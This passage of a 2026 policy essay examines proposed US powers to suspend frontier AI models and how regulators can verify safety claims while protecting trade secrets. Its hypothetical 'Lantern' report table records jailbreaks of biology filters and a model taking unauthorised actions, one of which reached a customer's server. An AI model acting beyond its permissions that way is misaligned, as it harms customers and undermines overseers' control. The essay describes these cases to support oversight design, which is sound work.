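Obernolte's bill would replace this improvised power with a defined one. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk and treats it as imminent if it is present or impending. An order could cover development and use inside the company as well as release, so it could have applied to the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Any developer, whatever its revenue, could be subject to an order if it has a model above 10^26 operations. A licensed private verifier that found such a risk would have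 to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The procedure has two stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The order lapses after at most 45 days.
2. **Final order.** The Secretary makes a written finding with the facts behind it. The order lapses after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

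Every order must state what would end it. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The developer can see the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that the evidence is adequate. A decision made after the 30-day deadline can still lead to a final order, but only while the provisional order is in force, and that order lapses if the Secretary has not decided by day 45. Officials therefore have a reason to decide quickly, because a long delay favours the developer.

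Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

| Power | Who decides | What they must find | How long it lasts | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A restriction is necessary and appropriate | Until the Commission or a court ends it | EU courts |
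| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | A risk of military-intelligence use, or a technology essential to security | Until the department lifts it | Courts, on disputed and narrow grounds |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary view | Up to 45 days | Constitutional claims only |
| FRONTIER Act, final | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, with written facts | 90 days, renewable | Federal court in Washington |

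The suspension of Fable can illustrate how the bill would work. If Lutnick had served a provisional order under the bill on June 12 and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the next day, the decision would have been due by July 13, and the provisional order could have lasted until July 20 without a final order. The real suspension ended on June 30, before either date. Under the bill, Anthropic would have received written reasons and a stated condition for ending the order, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. Anthropic could also have asked the Secretary to withdraw the order, with an answer due in 14 days. But no judge would have been involved, and the public might have seen nothing, because the bill requires publication only of final orders and withdrawals.

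Lutnick would have found the order harder to write, however, because he would have had to cite code repairs that Haiku 4.5 could match as evidence of a foreseeable, material and impending risk of a mass-casualty event or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's argument about other models might still not have settled the matter, because the bill excludes risks from information that anyone can find elsewhere but does not count other general-purpose AI models as sources.

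The penalties are far heavier than California's. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, or $450 million over a full provisional order, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened on June 12, but it applies only when the official acts on that ground, in whole or in substantial part. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence and emerging technology. A later Secretary could cite the same grounds and argue that the clause did not apply, and a court would have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

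### The bill's prospects

In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the laws the bill targets. The California and New York laws give states no power to block a release, but states have moved faster than Congress, and under the bill they could no longer legislate on these subjects before Congress does.

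Obernolte introduced the bill in July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September he hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a vote in December. By the end of November, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

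Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January expires and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to choose which bills get a hearing, but four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A federal power to block releases would therefore still need some Republican support, and the details of the emergency orders could change a good deal before passage.

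### Judges, intelligence agencies and kill switches

Anthropic's draft bill would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. Federal judges sometimes issue temporary restraining orders within a day, on limited evidence and for about two weeks, so this need not be slow. The White House had Amazon's warning on Thursday and sent its letter on Friday evening. In that time, a lawyer could have taken the same evidence to a judge, who could have asked whether other models did the same thing.

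A judge would be less useful where the evidence is secret or highly technical. Courts can hear classified evidence in private, but few judges could tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one without help. A quick report from CAISI would help them more than the competing experts each side would hire.

The American AI Security Act would make the National Security Agency (NSA) the reviewer and give it 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency and can compare a model's abilities with those of foreign spies. But it has no special knowledge of pathogens. It also habitually works in secret, so outsiders would have trouble telling a sound decision from a political one. If a model stays at the frontier for about six months, a 60-day review would take up a third of that time.

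A review before release looks for dangers that nobody has found yet, while an emergency order or an injunction deals with one that someone has reported. The Hugging Face breach led to another proposal for emergency action, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports.

A review needs a rule for what happens when the deadline passes without a decision. If the developer must keep waiting, officials can stop a model without ever giving a reason, and an understaffed agency will do so by accident. If the developer may go ahead, a dangerous model could get through because two testers were ill. Release is the better default for a model that no test has yet shown to be dangerous, provided that officials can still issue an emergency order. But if the developer caused the delay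 by withholding access or records, it should have to wait.

### Voluntary agreements after June

The main voluntary agreement is September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which gives nobody the legal power to stop a release. It is only "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

But since June, companies have had more reason to comply with the government's voluntary requests. On June 26, the day Lutnick let some users back onto Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said that it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow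 the path laid out in the June order. That threat makes the voluntary review somewhat like a licence, except that it has no published test for passing and no right of appeal.

When the controls ended, Anthropic made its own promises about models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It will give officials earlier access to these models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. These commitments are sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic offered them freely or had to make them to get Fable back.

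### Political use and delay

The June episode is some evidence that officials may use a blocking power for political ends. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, and Rozenshtein describes the letter as standardless and partly the product of personality conflicts. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. But the administration restored access in under three weeks and asked OpenAI for restraint at about the same time, which suggests that punishing Anthropic was not its only aim. OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows whether it would have received a letter if it had refused.

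A Secretary could also favour a developer by not acting on a verifier's warning about its model, since the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary only to consider the warning. A court could not easily correct this, because there would be no order to review. Requiring the Secretary to tell Congress within a few days why a warning did not lead to an order would at least put the decision on record.

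Most protections against abuse of the power to block releases cause delay, and how much depends on when they apply. If a judge has to approve an order before it takes effect, attackers may have another day or two with a dangerous model. If the judge reviews the order a week afterward, attackers get no extra time, but a developer with a harmless model loses a week of sales. For a danger that might kill thousands of people, the review should come afterward. The FRONTIER Act puts the review after the order, but it makes the developer wait up to 45 days for a court, longer than the 18 days Fable's suspension lasted.

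Congress could fix this by letting the district court review a provisional order after ten days. Officials could still act on the evening they received a warning. They would then have ten days to repeat the test, which is longer than several outside evaluators have had to examine a whole model.

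## Telling regulators enough while protecting trade secrets

Officials who have ten days to repeat a test need the test itself. For a reported jailbreak, they need the exact wording of the attack, access to the model with the same filters customers get, and the developer's records of who else has tried the attack. A developer may hesitate to share these because competitors want to know how its model works, criminals want the jailbreak, and hackers could steal the information from government computers.

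### What a regulator has to see

The information officials need depends on the claim they are checking. If a developer claims that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, they need to know which version was tested, how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, and what the model answered. They rarely need to know how the network is built. To check a claim that the safeguards hold, they need the record of attacks on them, including the ones that worked. To check a claim that the model behaves well, they need transcripts, the model's written reasoning and a few facts about training, such as whether the developer penalised the model for suspicious thoughts.

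Developers most want to protect their models' weights, architecture (how the network's layers fit together), training data and training methods, and their plans for unreleased products. The weights are the most valuable of these, but officials can test a model on the developer's computers without receiving a copy of the weights. Product plans rarely matter to a safety claim, apart from the release date, which determines how long officials have to review the model.

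Training data is harder to leave out. Someone has to search it for test questions to find out whether a high score reflects contamination. If a developer says it removed dangerous biology from the data, someone has to check what the filter caught and missed.

Harmless-looking figures can also give away a secret when a rival combines them. If a developer publishes a total of 3 × 10^26 operations and a training text of 25 trillion tokens, anyone can use the usual formula (6 × weights × tokens) to work out that the model has about 2 trillion weights:

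3 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 2.5 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^12

The public needs to know only that the model's training compute is above a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, but an official who checks this needs the underlying figures.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A faster training method and a working jailbreak are both secrets, but they call for different treatment. The developer loses money if the training method gets out. Officials can safely read it because they don't sell models, and the developer is free to give it away. But other people may get hurt if a jailbreak gets out, so the developer's consent doesn't make it safe to publish.

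Training methods and attack details should also go to different readers. A developer should never have to show its training method to a competitor, but a competitor's safety staff may need to see a jailbreak, since it could work on their model too. Attack details should therefore go to everyone who can fix the problem and to nobody else.

Trade secrets and dangerous information can both stop needing protection. A training method loses its value once rivals discover it for themselves, and a jailbreak becomes fairly safe to describe once every affected developer has blocked it. Instructions for making a pathogen, however, do not become safe to share over time.

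Some information is both a trade secret and a security risk, such as the inner workings of a classifier, which cost money to develop and would help an attacker. Much of what companies would rather not publish is neither. A failed test or an employee's objection may embarrass a company, but California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't allow companies to redact information just because it is embarrassing.

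### What the law protects

Under federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by honest means. A training method easily qualifies, but a released model's score on a public benchmark hardly does, because any customer can run the benchmark. The score of a version without safeguards is harder to classify because customers can't reproduce it, but the developer would still have to explain how a rival could profit from knowing it.

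A company that gives information to an American agency also has to worry about the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from others. In 2011 the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country had received in food stamps. The department refused, and lower courts ruled for the newspaper because they found that releasing the figures would cause no substantial competitive harm.

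The Supreme Court reversed this in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that keeps its test results private could therefore probably stop an agency from releasing them, and wouldn't have to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The rule favors companies and can protect embarrassing results as well as valuable ones. But a 2016 amendment to the act favors disclosure, allowing agencies to withhold records only if they foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects.

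Exemption 4 gives less protection to results that government testers produce themselves, because the government did not get them from the company. An official who leaks a company's secrets can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

### When forced disclosure is a taking

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides in order to sell them. From 1972 to 1978, the law let companies mark such data as secret and promised to protect it. Congress then changed the law to allow disclosure. The Court held that publishing data submitted under that promise could be a taking that required compensation. Publishing data submitted after the change would not be a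 taking, because Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell.

Before developers submit anything, legislators should therefore decide what the public will see, because breaking a promise of secrecy may be expensive. But advance notice doesn't always make disclosure lawful. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to list each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish the lists, even though those companies had also known the terms.

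Elon Musk's company xAI brought the main test of these ideas in AI on December 29, 2025, when it sued over AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argues that the law violates its free speech rights, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

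In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge to it continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not decide that the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses. xAI's takings claim required it to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret, and the judge found the claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI's position was probably weaker because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, which Hattingh notes in a commentary on the case.

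The company appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). Several groups filed briefs supporting California in July, including the Knight Institute, which argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large technology companies control what the public can learn about these systems. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in the year.

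A ruling for xAI on its takings claim against AB 2013 would give developers little to use against SB 53's rules on disclosing test results. AB 2013 requires publication and has no exemption for trade secrets, whereas SB 53 lets developers redact them. A ruling for xAI on free speech could do more damage to SB 53, because that law also makes companies publish statements they might prefer not to make.

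### Redaction rules

The EU's AI Act gives officials broad access to information about AI models but restricts what they do with it. On request, a developer must give the AI Office documents on its model's architecture, number of weights, training data and computation. The office can also seek access to the model itself, including its source code. Officials and the experts who help them must protect trade secrets, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it.

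The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) leaves much more to the developer. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act sets stricter rules for reports by licensed verifiers (IVOs) than for reports that developers write themselves.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, developers' reports | FRONTIER Act, verifiers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a cut | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | The same as for developers' reports, except that privacy replaces compliance with other laws |
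| Limit on cuts | Must be necessary | No test of necessity | Only as far as reasonably necessary |
| Who gets the full text | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | The Under Secretary for AI Security | The Under Secretary, and the US attorney general on request |
| Who can challenge a cut | No set procedure, though the state attorney general can sue | No set procedure | The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general |

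All three require the developer to describe and justify its redactions. California's attorney general would have trouble proving that a redaction was unnecessary without seeing the redacted text. Employees may be the best source of that information. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general and bars developers from using contracts to silence them. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are exempt from public-records requests, and only state staff with a specific need may read them.

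Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary has 30 days to rule on a challenge to a developer's redactions and may read the full report in private. The same official can also bring a challenge, but journalists, researchers and the verifier who wrote the report cannot. The bill doesn't specify what happens after a ruling against the developer, though a developer that publishes a wrongly redacted report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

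The bill's most troubling ground for redaction is "risk-prevention mechanisms", because these are a large part of what a safety report covers. A developer could use this ground to hide how weak its filters are. Congress could limit it to details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

The bill also exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from FOIA once the Under Secretary has them, so nobody would have to argue over whether Exemption 4 applies. As written, this clause doesn't cover the full versions of developers' own reports.

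Anthropic's June 2026 proposal has a better way to check redactions. An independent evaluator would read the full risk report, then publish a review that covers whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. Anthropic also proposes that a reader of the public report should be able to reach roughly the same overall conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has read the full one. This is a better standard than a list of permitted grounds for redaction, because a developer can usually find a permitted ground for a redaction that misleads people.

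Evaluators would promise not to copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They could publish nearly anything else, including complaints about the developer. Evaluators can work with these terms because they know in advance what they have to leave out. METR could not know this for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had the right to block some of its conclusions about the model.

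### Checking without taking a copy

The simplest way to protect a document is to let people read it only on the developer's premises. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict annual auditors' copying and note-taking and require them to work on site. A ban on notes would go too far, because nobody can audit hundreds of pages from memory. Auditors could instead leave their notes on site until the developer has checked them for information agreed to be secret, which it would have to do within a few days. Any restrictions on the licensed verifiers would have to be narrow, and a verifier would have to report any that materially limited its work.

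Government testers with security clearances can also use classified information, but clearances can take months, and the requirement excludes most foreign experts.

A harder problem arises when both sides have something to hide. An agency may not want a developer to see its test questions, and the developer won't hand over its weights. A secure computing environment can help:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single weight.
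2. The developer loads the encrypted weights into a sealed part of a computer, and the agency loads its encrypted questions. Neither side can read what the other has loaded.
3. The hardware issues a signed statement that identifies the program it is running and the fingerprint of the weights.
4. The program runs the test and releases only what both sides agreed to, such as a total score.
5. After release, the agency checks that the model serving customers has the same fingerprint.

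This approach suits tests that a program can grade, such as capture-the-flag exercises. It is much less useful for red teaming or studying how a model behaves, where testers have to read the model's answers and follow up on anything odd. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from sealed processors, and a frontier model runs on many chips at once, all of which need protection.

The fingerprint is useful even without the sealed computer. A developer can publish it on release day at almost no expense. If there is a dispute later, an inspector can recompute it on site and check whether the tested model and the released one have the same weights. This check wouldn't reveal a change to the filters, which need their own fingerprint.

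### One report in three versions

Suppose a developer has tested a model called Lantern, and publishes one version of its report while giving the regulator a fuller one. Evaluators can see everything they need to repeat the tests, but only in the developer's offices. The regulator may inspect this material there too, but doesn't take it away.

| Full finding | Public version | Added for the regulator | Added for evaluators, on site |
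|---|---|---|---|
| Training took 3 × 10^26 operations on 25 trillion tokens | "Above 10^26 operations" | Both figures and the chip records behind them | Nothing |
| Lantern scored 61% on virology problems, against 40% for experts, and gave real help with two of five steps in making a weapon | Both scores and "two of five steps" | Which two steps | The questions and Lantern's answers |
| One of three expert teams beat the biology filters after 70 hours, on 6 of 20 tasks; after a fix, it failed in 40 more hours | All of these numbers | The type of attack and how the fix works | The attack itself |
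| Lantern took 14 unauthorised actions in 2,000 simulated tasks, and one in real use that reached a customer's server | The counts and what Lantern did | The customer's name and the incident log | Full transcripts, with Lantern's reasoning |
| The developer filtered virology papers out of the training data | That it did so, and how well the filter worked | The topics it removed | The filter, and samples of what it caught and missed |
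| A successor is due in March | Nothing | The date | Nothing |
| A biosecurity specialist objected to the release | The objection, without the name | The specialist's memo | A private interview with the specialist |

The exact training figures are a trade secret, because a rival could use them to calculate Lantern's size. The release date is also commercially sensitive. The public can judge Lantern without it, but the regulator needs it to schedule the next review.

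The cuts to the biology results protect the public rather than trade secrets. If the two steps were named, an attacker would learn where Lantern is most useful, and the questions and answers could serve as instructions. The regulator needs to know the steps so that it can warn laboratories and suppliers, but it doesn't need the questions and answers for that. Details of the attack on the filters go only to people who will rerun it and to any other developer whose model it might defeat.

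The customer's name is private, but the regulator needs it to check the developer's account with them. Transcripts may contain personal data and details of how the developer's tools work. The training filter is valuable, and a list of what it missed could point readers to dangerous papers. The public version leaves out the specialist's name to protect them, but includes their objection, because the only reason to hide it would be to avoid embarrassment.

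The public version shows that Lantern is dangerous without its filters, that experts have broken those filters once, and that one insider thinks they are still too weak. Someone with the full report would know much more but would probably reach the same view of the risk, so the cuts pass Anthropic's test. The cuts would fail the test if the developer had also removed the successful attack for cybersecurity reasons, because readers would then think that all three expert teams had failed to break the filters.

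### The American framework that the public can't read

Governments also keep secrets about testing. In its June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

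The administration finished the framework for the order's voluntary reviews by the August 1 deadline and planned to discuss it with industry on August 4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the administration would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, reports Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, which gave the biggest companies a head start in preparing for the framework.

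The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

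Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of withheld records that the government supplied on October 30. It covers 60 pages, and the government released none of them:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and has the date July 31. The government claims exemptions for national security, for cybersecurity information and for internal deliberations and legal advice.
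- A seven-page draft of an executive order dates from May 24. The government cites it as the record of its legal authority, although it is older than both the final order and the framework.
- The other 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before release. The government says it derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims. The case for withholding the partners' names is fairly strong, because customer lists are ordinary business secrets and spies would want to know who has early access. The case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The exemption for internal deliberations generally doesn't protect a policy once officials have adopted it, though the government also invokes the presidential communications privilege. Parts of the framework may be properly classified,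 but its seven pages probably contain at least one definition or deadline that officials could safely release.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks themselves secret. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, and publishing the questions may reveal which weaknesses American intelligence knows about. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some secrecy, arguing that the framework's real value is to give the government an early look at new hacking abilities. It also suggests that the government doesn't yet have much of a method to keep secret.

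But the threshold is secret too. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets it, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. A company can't plan its testing around a threshold it doesn't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same one to every company.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* sensibly proposes that officials publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it, but keep secret any details that could help an attacker. Medical students similarly know an exam's syllabus and pass mark but not its questions. Officials could, for example, publish a threshold that covers any model able to take over a defended company network without human help, and this would teach an attacker nothing.

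### Leaks, capture and over-redaction

Each extra copy of a secret raises the chance of a leak. If each copy has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, five copies have about a 5% chance of at least one leak, and 20 copies about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). The best remedy is to hold fewer copies, by reading documents on site and deleting data after use, as the EU requires. Penalties for leaking help with careless or disloyal staff but do little against foreign spies.

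Secrecy makes it harder to notice regulatory capture, in which officials start to serve the companies they oversee or the politicians above them. The Associated Press reports that CAISI, the renamed American testing centre, has stopped publishing its research, and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that someone could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

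A publication schedule set by law would be a partial remedy. If the centre had to publish at least a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release, a missing summary would be obvious, and officials would have to explain it. The summary could leave out attack details and trade secrets and still state what the testers concluded.

Inspectors can catch over-redaction more easily by sampling than by reading everything. If a developer makes 100 redactions in a year and 20 are improper, an inspector who checks ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Finding one could then require the developer to pay for a review of the rest. Redactions that protect trade secrets could also expire after two years unless the developer shows that the information is still valuable. Much of it won't be, because the field moves so fast. Redactions that protect the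 public would need a different rule, because information about a pathogen, for example, can still be dangerous after two years.

These remedies can work against each other. Letting fewer people read the full reports reduces leaks, but if all the readers work in one office, nobody outside can tell when that office ignores a warning. Having a few readers from separate institutions is safer. For example, a federal official, a state attorney general and an independent evaluator could each read the same report in the developer's building, and any of them could say publicly that a cut was misleading without revealing what was removed.
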